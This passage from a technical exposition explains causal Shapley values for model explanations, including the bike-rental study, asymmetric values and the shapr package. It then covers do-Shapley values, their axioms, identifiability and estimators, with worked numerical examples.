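The model then predicts rentals for the completed row. A conditional Shapley value would use different draws in the first two steps, because a cold day is evidence about the season and so about sinyear. Olsen's *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a tutorial with code, lists the steps for the coalition containing only cosyear: trend first, then sinyear given trend, then all four weather variables given the other three features. Most of the tutorial's runs use 1,000 passes per coalition. The seven features form $2^7 = 128$ coalitions,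 whose values go into the usual Shapley formula.

Heskes and colleagues assume that the features jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ estimated from the training data. If $A$ contains the features to draw in one step and $B$ those they respond to, then $A$ is normal with

$$\text{mean } \mu_A + \Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}(x_B - \mu_B), \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma_{AA} - \Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\Sigma_{BA}.$$

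The theorem itself does not require normality, and any method of sampling from conditional distributions will do.

The published pseudocode departs from the theorem in one detail. When two or more features of a confounded group are missing, it draws each one separately, with a comment that they can be drawn independently. The theorem uses a joint distribution for such a group. The hidden cause still acts on features that nobody has intervened on, so they should still vary together. With separate draws, even $v(\varnothing)$ could differ from the average prediction, which is the intended baseline for the attributions. An implementation should draw the missing features of a group jointly.

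### Marginal and conditional values as special cases

When all the features are in a single group, the group has no parents, and the formula yields one of the two older value functions. If the features are confounded, the right-hand side reduces to $P(X_{\bar S})$, and causal Shapley values equal marginal Shapley values. If the features influence each other, the right-hand side reduces to $P(X_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$, and causal Shapley values equal conditional Shapley values.

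The corollaries show when the older methods can be interpreted causally. To interpret marginal values as the effects of changing features in the world, one must assume that no feature influences any other. The same interpretation of conditional values requires every correlation between features to come from mutual influence. Neither assumption fits the bicycle example, where the season affects the weather but not the reverse.

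### The bike-rental study

Heskes and colleagues randomly split the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They used 100 rounds of training to fit an XGBoost model, which sums the outputs of many decision trees. They then computed causal and marginal Shapley values for the test days.

The marginal values attribute the predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal values for cosyear span a much wider range than the marginal ones, while those for temperature span a narrower range, so season gets much more of the credit for busy summers and quiet winters. One would expect this if the model relies mostly on temperature and season affects its predictions through temperature.

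The season group is an awkward choice for the confounding assumption. Cosyear and sinyear are coordinates of one point on a circle, set by the date, so nobody can change one independently of the other. If one fixes cosyear at its value for 1 January and draws sinyear independently, most of the resulting pairs belong to no date. Critics of marginal values object to such impossible combinations. The normal approximation adds to the problem, because about 16% of draws from a normal distribution with sinyear's mean and variance fall outside the range from −1 to 1. This matters less for a model made of trees, which treats any value above the largest one in training like the largest one. Treating cosyear and sinyear as a single player would avoid the impossible pairs.

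### Two days at 13 °C

The most telling part of the study compares 10 October and 3 December 2012. The temperatures were about 13 °C and 13.27 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both the temperature and the prediction are low for October and high for December. (Olsen's code uses 9 October, as does a plot by a co-author of the original paper, Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*.)

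Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Asymmetric values, which use only the causal orders, put most of the weight on cosyear. Causal values credited both features and explained the two days differently.

A simplified model with invented numbers shows where the differences come from. Suppose the prediction rises by 100 rentals per degree and does not use season directly. The average temperature is 15 °C over the year, 16 °C around the October date and 6 °C around the December date. On a 13 °C day the prediction is 200 below average, which the methods divide as follows:

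| Method | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal | +50 | −250 | −450 | +250 |
| Asymmetric | +100 | −300 | −900 | +700 |

In the asymmetric row, season gets the difference between the seasonal average and the annual average, and temperature gets the day's difference from the seasonal average. The causal row is the mean of the other two rows, because half of the orderings put season first and half put temperature first.

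Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because it fits norm theory, a psychological account on which people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. Thirteen degrees is mild for December and cool for October, and an explanation that treats the two alike omits something most people would mention. This is a reasonable argument against marginal values, but the illustration shows only how the methods differ. There is no true attribution to compare them with, and since no users took part, the illustration cannot show whether people understand the model better with one explanation than with another. Heskes and colleagues themselves call for user studies. According to the conference's meta-review, some reviewers found the experiments "very sketchy". The meta-reviewer also asked for complex cases in which crediting only the root cause would be wrong.

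The comparison also left out conditional values averaged over all orders. Olsen added them and found them "extremely similar" to the causal ones on both days. The reason is the same as in the two-feature chain, where causal and conditional values coincide when the model ignores the cause and uses only the effect. This model likewise seems to make little direct use of season. The example therefore supports accounting for dependence between features, but it gives hardly any support for choosing intervention over conditioning.

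In a second example, in the supplement, Heskes and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease. They placed gender, age, education and the number of APOE4 alleles (a genetic risk factor) first in the causal order, then the protein amyloid beta, then two further biomarkers. The features depended on each other only weakly, so the causal values were close to the marginal ones. Neither dataset produced causal values that differed clearly from those of both older methods, so the case for causal values rests on their definition and on constructed examples such as the salary model.

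### All orders or only causal ones

Asymmetric Shapley values come from Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020). They replace the plain average over feature orders $\pi$ with a weighted one,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr],$$

where the weights add up to 1. Of the four Shapley properties, only symmetry can fail. To favour root causes, one gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero to all others. For the bicycles this leaves $1! \times 2! \times 4! = 48$ of the 5,040 orders, and only 20 of the 128 coalitions ever occur.

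Frye and colleagues regard the loss of symmetry as an advantage. Suppose two features determine each other exactly. They then carry the same information about the prediction, so symmetry requires splitting the credit equally, even if one causes the other and the analyst would prefer to credit the cause. In a model of census data that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, sex had a fairly small symmetric value. When age, sex, native country and race were placed first, sex had the largest value, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

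Heskes and colleagues argue that the choice of orders is separate from the choice of value function. Frye and colleagues condition on the coalition by observation, but an interventional value function can also be averaged over causal orders only. The results are often the same. In a causal order, a later group never enters the coalition before an earlier group is complete, so the coalition contains no effects that could be evidence about missing causes. If all groups are also mutually influencing, asymmetric causal values exactly equal asymmetric conditional values (the third corollary of Theorem 1). For the bicycles, the two value functions can differ only for the two coalitions that contain trend and exactly one of the season coordinates, which explains why Heskes and colleagues could barely tell the two sets of values apart.

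### A causal link of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues use the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, to show a drawback of the asymmetric average. Suppose the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the prediction to be explained is 1. With neither feature known, the expected prediction is ½. With one known, it is still ½, because the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both known, it is 1. Whichever feature comes second therefore adds ½, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ¼.

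Suppose the analyst draws an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$, although $X_1$ has no effect on $X_2$. The features remain independent, so the value function does not change and the symmetric values stay at (¼, ¼). But the asymmetric average now includes only the order with $X_1$ first, so its values change to (0, ½), or to (½, 0) if the arrow points the other way.

To see what happens near zero, Heskes and colleagues let the inputs agree with probability $(1 + \varepsilon)/2$, so that $\varepsilon$ measures the strength of the link. Their value functions give the following attributions for the case $X_1 = 0$, $X_2 = 1$, where the prediction is 1:

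| Graph and strength | Symmetric causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| No arrow, $\varepsilon = 0$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $X_1 \to X_2$, $\varepsilon = 0$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.50) |
| $X_1 \to X_2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | (0.25, 0.30) | (0, 0.55) |

Symmetric causal values depend on the graph only through the value function. As the link weakens, the interventional distributions approach the marginal ones, and the attributions change smoothly. Asymmetric values also depend on the graph through the weights, which change abruptly when an arrow is added or removed, so the attributions jump when the link's strength reaches zero. Heskes and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training 100 neural networks, each on 100 data points, for every link strength they tried. The jump matters in practice because we cannot distinguish a very weak link from no link with finite data, yet adding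 a doubtful arrow can move a quarter of the prediction's range from one feature to the other.

### When causes have a clear time order

The XOR result looks less strange if the inputs are two coin tosses, one after the other. After the first toss the forecast is still ½, and the second toss settles it. The attribution (0, ½) correctly gives the change in the forecast at each toss, even though the first coin has no influence on the second. The order here isn't a doubtful modelling choice, because the tosses happen in that order regardless of how strongly the first affects the second.

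Frye and colleagues tested this case on recordings of brain activity. Each recording lasts one second and has 178 time steps, and a recurrent neural network classifies it as seizure or no seizure. Symmetric values spread the importance over the whole second, because each recording is an arbitrary slice of continuous activity with no special part. With the steps in time order, the values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because later steps added very little information to the earlier ones.

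These values can also be checked. The average value of step $t$ over the dataset is the accuracy the model gains from that step once it has all the earlier ones, so the average values up to $t$ add up to the gain in accuracy from the first $t$ steps. Accuracy here means the average probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Frye and colleagues trained separate classifiers on just the first $t$ steps, for many values of $t$, and their accuracies closely matched these sums. The bike-rental study has no comparable test for symmetric causal values.

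The choice of order can also help answer questions that aren't about root causes. In a synthetic example of college admissions, men and women apply to departments of different competitiveness, and 62% of men and 38% of women are admitted. A second version adds unrecorded referrals that favour men, which changes the rates to 64% and 36%. Frye and colleagues placed department before gender, against the causal order, to measure what gender adds once the choice of department is known. Gender's value was zero in the first version and clearly above zero in the second. Symmetric values, which mix both orders, were nonzero in both versions.

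Psychological research does not establish whether people would prefer symmetric or asymmetric Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues cite one theory that people judge causes by imagining different scenarios, which suits the symmetric average over all orders, and another that people mainly credit the root cause when events follow one another in time, which suits asymmetric values. They conclude that asymmetric values may be preferable where causality comes from a clear temporal order, and that symmetric values are safer where the causal graph may be wrong. Frye and colleagues advise users to have an expert verify any causal knowledge before building it into the weights.

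### The shapr package

Heskes and colleagues released their code as CauSHAPley, an adaptation of an early version of the R package shapr that supports only the normal distribution. The current shapr has taken over the method and extended it, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, describe. Three arguments of its main function select the kind of Shapley value:

| Shapley value | `asymmetric` | `causal_ordering` | `confounding` |
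|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional (default) | FALSE | none | none |
| Marginal | FALSE | none | TRUE |
| Causal | FALSE | list of groups | TRUE or FALSE per group |
| Asymmetric conditional | TRUE | list of groups | none |
| Asymmetric causal | TRUE | list of groups | TRUE or FALSE per group |

For the bicycle data, the user numbers the features from 1 to 7 and writes `list(1, 2:3, 4:7)` for the order and `c(FALSE, TRUE, FALSE)` for the confounding. A Python wrapper, shaprpy, accepts the same settings.

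Users who doubt that the features are normally distributed can sample in other ways, such as with Gaussian copulas, conditional inference trees or a neural network called vaeac. Causal values require one of these sampling methods. The package can also compute conditional values by regressing the model's predictions on the features in $S$, but that regression estimates the observational average, $E[f(X) \mid X_S]$, and causal values need the interventional one.

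The number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature, so for larger problems the package samples them. It relies on KernelSHAP, a method that recovers Shapley values from a weighted regression of $v(S)$ on indicators of which features are in $S$. With $n$ features, a coalition of size $s$ has the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)},$$

which is largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. Jullum and colleagues report that two refinements, sampling each coalition together with its complement and correcting the weights, match the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

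Causal values are slower to compute than conditional ones, although Heskes and colleagues wrote that their method adds no computational complexity. A single coalition may need a chain of draws, each depending on the last. With six players (temperature and felt temperature counted as one), 64 coalitions and 144 days to explain, Olsen's run took 15.4 seconds for causal values and 4.8 for conditional ones. Asymmetric causal values took 1.5 seconds, because only 12 coalitions respect the causal order. The sampling method can affect running time far more. Asymmetric causal values for all seven features took about 4.5 seconds with the normal distribution and 462 with vaeac, which has to train a network first.

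Jullum and colleagues' package page lists a development version from December 2026. Its documentation explains how to derive the two causal arguments from a graph drawn in other software, such as dagitty, and has a section on graphs that a list of groups cannot represent. According to the changelog from Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian Computing Center, the package can now also divide a model's overall loss among the features, with causal and asymmetric values as options.

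The user must still choose the graph. A user who is unsure which graph is right can compute the values under several and check which attributions persist. Bucur cites a study that used causal Shapley values with three plausible partial orders to examine socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 in the United States.

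## do-Shapley values for an outcome: the axioms of Jung et al.

Causal Shapley values require a model that one can run on any row of data. A company that wants to know why customers renew their subscriptions has no such model of its customers. It can train a model to predict renewals, but the factors that drive the predictions may not be the ones that cause customers to renew.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show this with a simulation in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They generated data on 10,000 customers from known equations and trained an XGBoost model to predict renewal from eight features. They left out two features that a company would struggle to measure: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer encounters. Standard Shapley values ranked discount, ad spend and bugs reported as the three most important features.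 More bug reports went with a higher predicted chance of renewal, and larger discounts with a lower one.

In the equations, however, ad spend and bug reports have no effect on renewal, and discounts have a small positive effect. Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs and are also more likely to report them. The sales staff give the largest discounts to customers who seem least interested. Ad spend rises with usage and after upgrades, both of which make renewal more likely. These correlations are useful for forecasting revenue, but they would mislead a manager deciding what to change.

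Jung and colleagues adopt the example for a video streaming service, where product need is now one of nine measured features. They call a model accessible if it can be evaluated on any input. The real process that produces customer retention is not accessible, so they attribute the outcome $Y$ itself, using data and a causal graph.

### Setting and definition

The graph has to specify every arrow, whereas Heskes and colleagues need only a partial order. But the graph can contain a double-headed arrow, $X_i \leftrightarrow X_j$, between any two variables with a hidden common cause, while a chain graph allows hidden common causes only within a group.

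Jung and colleagues also assume that the features are discrete, that $Y$ is bounded and that $Y$ comes last in the causal order. The first two assumptions are there for the estimators, since the definition only requires that the expectations exist. The third means that no feature can be an effect of $Y$, as a customer's answers to an exit survey might be. A later section examines what happens when a prediction task includes such features.

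The do-Shapley value of feature $i$ is the Shapley value for $v_Y(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. For the streaming service, it is the change in the expected renewal rate when the company fixes feature $i$ in addition to the features in $S$, averaged over coalitions $S$ with the Shapley weights.

These values divide up a change in the average outcome, even when $x$ describes a single customer. Suppose the outcome is hours watched next month, with an average of 20. If an intervention that gave everyone this customer's features would raise the average to 26, the do-Shapley values add up to 6. The customer may still watch only 15 hours. When $Y$ is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, and no hidden variable confounds it, Parafita and colleagues account for the gap by adding the noise as a player. Its share is the actual outcome minus the expected outcome, here $15 - 26 = -11$,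 so all the shares add up to $15 - 20 = -5$.

Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, object that do-Shapley values cannot attribute a change in a single outcome. Their alternative compares an observation with a reference, such as the same measurement a week earlier. They keep the noise as it was in the observation, return the features to their reference values one at a time, and average the resulting changes in the outcome over all orders. This answers a more specific question but requires the structural equations as well as the graph.

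### When the two proposals agree

If $Y$ is a model's output, then $Y = f(X)$ and $v_Y$ is the same function as $v_f$. Jung et al. therefore describe do-Shapley values as generalizing causal Shapley values to targets without an accessible model. To explain a model with their method, one replaces the outcome in the graph with the prediction and draws an arrow to it from every feature the model uses. The prediction automatically comes last because it causes none of the features.

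For a real outcome, the relation depends on the model's errors. Write $m(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$ for the best possible prediction, and suppose that no feature is an effect of $Y$ or shares a hidden cause with it. Rule 2 of do-calculus then gives $E[Y \mid do(x_S), x_{\bar S}] = m(x)$. Averaging over the features outside $S$ gives

$$v_f(S) - v_Y(S) = E[f(X) - m(X) \mid do(x_S)].$$

By linearity, each feature's causal Shapley value differs from its do-Shapley value by the Shapley value of the model's error. This error is averaged under intervention, so the difference can be large even if the model predicts well on the data. For example, a model that uses ad spend as a stand-in for usage and recent upgrades is accurate as long as the three move together. But raising the ad spend of inactive customers creates cases that are rare in the data, where the model may be wrong.

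Hidden common causes can make the two values differ even if the model makes the best possible predictions. Suppose half of all customers need the product. Among those who need it, 90% renew and 80% report a bug. Among the others, 50% renew and 20% report a bug. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. If need is hidden and the model's only input is whether a customer reported a bug, it correctly predicts a renewal rate of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$ for customers who did, compared with 0.70 overall. Filing a report on a customer's behalf would raise the average prediction by 0.12 but leave the chance of renewal unchanged, so the report's causal Shapley value is 0.12 and its do-Shapley value is 0.

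### The four axioms

Jung and colleagues justify their definition with four axioms. They shift $Y$ so that $E[Y] = 0$, which removes the baseline from the formulas.

- *Perfect assignment.* The shares add up to the effect of fixing all features: $\sum_i \phi_i = E[Y \mid do(x)]$.
- *Causal irrelevance.* If fixing feature $i$ never changes the distribution of $Y$, whatever else is fixed, its share is zero. In symbols, if $P(y \mid do(x_i, x_S)) = P(y \mid do(x_S))$ for all $y$ and all $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
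- *Causal symmetry.* If fixing feature $i$ always has the same effect as fixing feature $j$, their shares are equal. In symbols, if $P(y \mid do(x_i, x_S)) = P(y \mid do(x_j, x_S))$ for all $y$ and all $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- *Causal approximation.* The shares of the features in any coalition should approximate the effect of fixing that coalition. Formally, for some positive and bounded weights $\omega(S)$, the shares minimize

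$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \omega(S)\Bigl(E[Y \mid do(x_S)] - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr)^2.$$

Perfect assignment is the efficiency property for this value function. Causal irrelevance and causal symmetry correspond to the null-player and symmetry properties, but their conditions are stricter because they require whole distributions to be equal, whereas Shapley's properties require only equal averages. If a feature changes the spread of $Y$ but never its mean, causal irrelevance does not apply, but the feature's do-Shapley value is still zero.

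Under causal symmetry, a cause and its effect can get equal shares. If a switch closes a relay and the relay lights a lamp, turning on the switch has the same effect on the lamp as closing the relay by hand, so the switch and the relay get equal shares. Intrinsic causal contribution, a rival method discussed later, does not satisfy this axiom.

Jung and colleagues replace linearity with causal approximation. They want the sum of some features' shares to approximate the effect of fixing those features, but even the best additive approximation may not be close. Suppose the values in the rent example are effects on actual rents: fixing the size adds 600 euros, fixing the district adds 200, and fixing both adds 1,400. The Shapley values are 900 and 500, so each overstates the effect of fixing that feature alone by 300.

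### The uniqueness theorem

Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only attribution that satisfies all four axioms. Each axiom further narrows the set of possible attributions. Their proof resembles the classical argument for Shapley values, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) summarizes.

1. Causal approximation makes each share a linear function of the coalition values, because least-squares solutions are linear in the numbers they fit. Hence $\phi_i = \sum_S a^i_S\, v_Y(S)$ for some constants $a^i_S$. (This assumes that the weights $\omega$ are the same for every SCM.)
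2. Causal irrelevance pairs up the constants. Imagine an alarm that sounds only if every switch in a set $T$ is on, where all switches stay off unless someone turns them on. A switch outside $T$ is irrelevant, so its share must be zero. Applying this to every possible $T$, from the largest down, gives $a^i_{S \cup i} = -a^i_S$. Each share is therefore a weighted sum of the changes $v_Y(S \cup i) - v_Y(S)$.
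3. Causal symmetry, applied to interchangeable switches, makes the weight of each change depend only on the size of $S$. Call it $p_s$ for a coalition of size $s$.
4. Perfect assignment fixes the weights. When one adds up all the shares, each of the $s$ members of a coalition contributes its value with weight $p_{s-1}$, and each of the $n - s$ other features subtracts it with weight $p_s$. The total must contain only the value of the full set, so $n\,p_{n-1} = 1$ and $s\,p_{s-1} = (n-s)\,p_s$ for every size in between.

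With three features, for example, $p_2 = 1/3$, then $p_1 = 1/6$ and $p_0 = 1/3$. These are the Shapley weights.

Because $\omega$ must be bounded, the least-squares shares generally don't add up to the total. In the rent example, if each single feature and the pair have a weight of 1, the best shares are 800 and 400, which add up to 1,200 instead of 1,400. Raising only the pair's weight to 100 brings the total to about 1,397. No finite weight reaches 1,400, because at that total the pair would fit perfectly, and moving the shares slightly towards 600 and 200 would still reduce the weighted error. Taken literally, perfect assignment and causal approximation therefore contradict each other here.

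*Explaining by Removing* (2020) states that, in general, weighted least squares satisfies efficiency only with infinite weights on the empty and full coalitions. In practice, according to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), a large constant such as a million can replace the infinite weights. A cleaner fix is to impose the total as a constraint and fit only the other coalitions. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) proves that this gives exactly the Shapley values with the usual KernelSHAP weights. For the flat, it gives 900 and 500. The shares remain linear in the coalition values, so the rest of the uniqueness proof still holds.

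### What causal approximation presupposes

In causal approximation, the quantity to approximate for every coalition is $E[Y \mid do(x_S)]$, which is the value function $v_Y$. Yet Jung and colleagues stress that their axioms "do not restrict the value function to any fixed form", and they present do-Shapley values as unique among attributions based on any value function.

Without this axiom, a rule could divide the total equally among all features that are not causally irrelevant. Such a rule satisfies perfect assignment and causal irrelevance by construction. It also satisfies causal symmetry, because if one of two features with the same effects is irrelevant, so is the other. For the flat, it gives 700 euros each to size and district, although fixing the size alone has three times the effect of fixing the district alone. The other three axioms therefore allow attributions that ignore the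 effects of smaller coalitions.

Those axioms still exclude some alternatives. If $E[Y \mid x_S]$ replaced $E[Y \mid do(x_S)]$ in causal approximation, the least-squares problem would lead to conditional Shapley values, which can violate causal irrelevance. The theorem shows that the axioms are consistent with one another, once the total is a constraint, and that they allow only one way to divide the credit. It does not independently justify measuring a coalition by its average effect under intervention. Someone who cares about the median outcome, or about the effect on one particular customer, could consistently reject causal approximation.

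### Zero credit for features that do not cause the outcome

If no directed path leads from a feature to $Y$, rule 3 of do-calculus lets us drop an intervention on that feature, whichever other features we have fixed. The feature is then causally irrelevant, and its do-Shapley value is zero. In Dillon and colleagues' graph, this applies to ad spend and bugs reported, which have no arrows to renewal or to anything that affects it. Witter and colleagues remove all such features before computing anything.

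A feature that affects the outcome can also have a do-Shapley value of zero, for instance if its effects in different coalitions cancel or if the customer's value for that feature produces the average outcome.

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to causally irrelevant features. Suppose the company from the earlier example now measures product need as well as bug reports. Consider a customer who needs the product and has reported a bug. The expected renewal rate is 0.70 with neither feature known and 0.90 with need known, whether or not the report is also known. Only the expected rate for the report alone depends on the method.

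| Value function | $v(\{\text{report}\})$ | Share of report | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Interventional | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |

Observing the report raises the chance that the customer needs the product from 50% to 80%. The report's conditional value is half of the resulting increase of 0.12, even though producing more reports would not win the company any renewals. Jung and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a hidden cause makes two binary features always equal and only the second affects $Y$, which is equal to it. When both features are 1, their conditional Shapley values are ¼ each, while their do-Shapley values are 0 for the first and ½ for the second.

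Jung and colleagues justify the causal irrelevance axiom by saying that they want to understand what causes the outcome, "forcing zero contributions for variables not causing the outcome". This suits a manager who is choosing what to change, but it is less suitable for an analyst who wants to know which signs predict that a customer will leave, because a sign can be highly informative without influencing the outcome.

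### Attributing the outcome to a subset of features

Sometimes an analyst wants to divide the credit among only some of the features, such as the direct causes of $Y$. Jung and colleagues do this by projecting the graph onto the chosen features and the outcome:

- Draw an arrow from one variable to another if a directed path connects them in the original graph and every variable in between has been left out.
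- Draw a double-headed arrow between two variables if they have a common cause that has been left out, and the paths from it to both variables pass only through other omitted variables.

They then calculate do-Shapley values with the chosen features as the only players. Fixing any coalition of these features has the same effect as before, but there are fewer coalitions to average over, so the shares can change.

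In the salary example of Parafita and colleagues, the direct causes are education and seniority. Leaving out age, which influences both, creates a double-headed arrow between them, in addition to the existing arrow from education to seniority. For the younger graduate in a senior post, the shares are:

| Players | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | −0.047 | 0.394 | 0.161 |
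| Direct causes only | none | 0.359 | 0.148 |

Both rows add up to 0.5075 because fixing the direct causes determines the chance of a high salary, whatever the employee's age. The total can change with other subsets. For example, education alone would get $0.799 - 0.3925 = 0.406$.

Jung and colleagues suggest choosing only the direct causes as features if those that affect the outcome indirectly should get no credit. The projection gives age no credit, but it gives education credit for more than its direct effect. When education comes first in the order, it gets credit for making a senior post more likely. Its share of 0.359 is therefore larger than its marginal Shapley value of 0.313, which counts only the direct effect.

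An attribution that leaves out age still requires the recorded ages, because the effect of education on salary can't be identified without them.

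## Computing do-Shapley values from observational data

In the salary example, the do-Shapley values cannot be estimated without the employees' ages, however many employees the data include. Even with complete records, computation is difficult because 20 features form 1,048,576 coalitions, each with its own interventional expectation $E[Y \mid do(x_S)]$. An analyst must know that all of these expectations are identifiable, and must find a way to compute the average without estimating each one separately.

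### A condition that covers every coalition

Existing algorithms can decide whether a graph identifies a given effect, but running one for each coalition takes exponential time. Jung and colleagues prove a condition that covers all coalitions at once. Do-Shapley values are identifiable if no path of double-headed arrows, even one through several variables, joins a variable to one of its children (the variables it affects directly). Without the ages, the salary graph does not meet this condition, because education and its child seniority share a hidden cause. The condition can be checked by searching outwards from each variable along the double-headed arrows. With $n$ variables and at most about $n^2$ arrows, this takes $O(n^3)$ steps.

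A graph without hidden confounders always passes. The formula is then

$$E[Y \mid do(x_S)] = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} E[Y \mid x] \prod_{j \notin S} P(x_j \mid \text{pre}(x_j)),$$

where $\text{pre}(x_j)$ stands for the values of the features before $j$ in the causal order. As in the single-feature version of the formula of Heskes and colleagues, the features in $S$ have no factors in the product.

One simulation by Jung and colleagues has three binary features, here called $A$, $B$ and $C$. $A$ and $B$ are independent causes of $C$, and all three affect the outcome. $A$ equals 1 with probability 0.8 and $B$ with probability 0.4. $C$ is 1 whenever $A$ and $B$ both are, and otherwise has a 30% chance of being 1. The expected outcome for feature values $a$, $b$ and $c$ is $3a + b + 0.4c$.

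Take a case in which all three features equal 1. If the coalition contains only $C$, its causes keep their usual distributions:

$$E[Y \mid do(C=1)] = \sum_{a,b} E[Y \mid a, b, 1]\,P(a)\,P(b) = 3(0.8) + 0.4 + 0.4 = 3.2.$$

If it contains only $A$, then $C$ responds. The chance that $C = 1$ becomes $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, and the value is $3 + 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.58 = 3.632$. The same steps give the other coalitions:

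| Value function | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3.010 | 3.632 | 3.744 | 3.200 | 4.400 | 3.800 | 3.800 | 4.400 |
| Conditional | 3.010 | 3.632 | 3.744 | 3.713 | 4.400 | 4.090 | 4.191 | 4.400 |

The rows differ only where the coalition contains $C$ but not both of its causes, because observing $C = 1$ is evidence that $A$ and $B$ are 1. The do-Shapley values are 0.617 for $A$, 0.673 for $B$ and 0.101 for $C$. Conditional Shapley values are 0.449, 0.556 and 0.385, so $C$ gets almost four times as much. ($B$ comes out ahead of $A$ in spite of its smaller coefficient, because $A$ is usually 1 anyway.)

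The do-Shapley values could still be computed from observational data if $A$ and $B$ had a hidden common cause, since neither is a child of the other. When only $C$ is fixed, the sum would use the joint distribution $P(a, b)$ instead of $P(a)P(b)$. When only $A$ is fixed, $B$ would still follow $P(b)$ rather than $P(b \mid a)$, because intervening on $A$ gives no information about the hidden cause.

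### Weighting, regression and their combination

With real data, one has to estimate the quantities needed to compute do-Shapley values. Jung and colleagues build three estimators, for graphs without hidden confounders and for graphs in which no feature influences another. The coalition $\{C\}$ illustrates how they work.

*Inverse probability weighting* uses only the rows with $C = 1$. In these rows, $A$ and $B$ are both 1 more often than in the full data, because that combination always produces $C = 1$, while each of the others produces it 30% of the time. Dividing each row's outcome by $h(a, b)$, the probability that $C = 1$ given the causes of $C$, corrects for this. For a larger coalition, the divisor is a product of such probabilities, one for each member.

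*Outcome regression* fits a model $\mu(a, b)$ of the expected outcome when $C = 1$, applies it to every row regardless of the row's actual $C$, and averages the predictions. With several fixed features, the method works backwards through the causal order. It regresses the outcome on the last fixed feature and everything before it, sets that feature to its fixed value, and uses the resulting prediction as the outcome in the next regression. This allows features between two fixed ones to respond to the earlier one.

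*Double machine learning* starts from the regression and uses the weights to correct it. With $m$ rows of data, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[\hat\mu(a_k,b_k) + \frac{\mathbf 1(c_k = 1)}{\hat h(a_k,b_k)}\bigl(y_k - \hat\mu(a_k,b_k)\bigr)\right],$$

where hats mark estimated models and $\mathbf 1(c_k = 1)$ is 1 for rows with $C = 1$ and 0 for the rest. For fixed $\hat\mu$ and $\hat h$, the average error is

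$$E\left[\left(1 - \frac{h}{\hat h}\right)(\hat\mu - \mu)\right].$$

The estimate is right if either model is right, because the two models' errors multiply. Suppose the regression ignores $A$ and $B$ and predicts 3.713, the average outcome of rows with $C = 1$, for every row. Correct weights then produce a correction of $-0.513$, which restores the true value of 3.2. Suppose instead that the regression is correct but the analyst uses the overall 52.4% chance of $C = 1$ as everyone's probability. The regression's residuals average zero for every combination of $A$ and $B$, so the correction is zero despite the wrong weights, and the estimate is still 3.2. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 3.713, the conditional value.

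The product also helps when both models are merely imprecise. If each error shrinks like $m^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks like $m^{-1/2}$, as fast as the sampling error of an ordinary average. Jung and colleagues train the models on one half of the data and average over the other half, then swap the halves and combine the results, so that no model is applied to rows whose noise it may have fitted. They approximate the sum over coalitions by drawing feature orders at random and averaging each feature's contribution over them, which adds an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of orders.

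To estimate the effect of fixing $C = 0$, every estimator needs rows with $C = 0$ for each combination of $C$'s causes. In the simulated data, $C$ is never 0 when $A$ and $B$ are both 1, a combination that makes up 32% of cases. Weighting leaves these cases out of the average, and regression has to extrapolate to them.

### The simulations of Jung et al.

The main experiments use three graphs over the three features: the one above, a version that adds a hidden common cause of $A$ and $B$, and a version that keeps this cause but in which $A$ and $B$ no longer influence $C$. Jung and colleagues generated 50 datasets at each of five sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows, fitted the models with gradient boosting, and averaged over 20 random orders. They knew the equations, so they could compare each estimate with the true do-Shapley value.

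With good models, the three estimators performed about equally well. As the theory predicts, double machine learning converged fastest and varied least after Jung and colleagues added errors that shrank like $m^{-1/4}$, and it also converged when they deliberately misspecified either the regression or the weights.

They also compared each method's ranking of the features with the true do-Shapley ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and $-1$ for reversed ones.

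| Graph | Double machine learning | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause of A and B | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| No hidden confounders | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| No influence between features | 0.93 | 0.52 |

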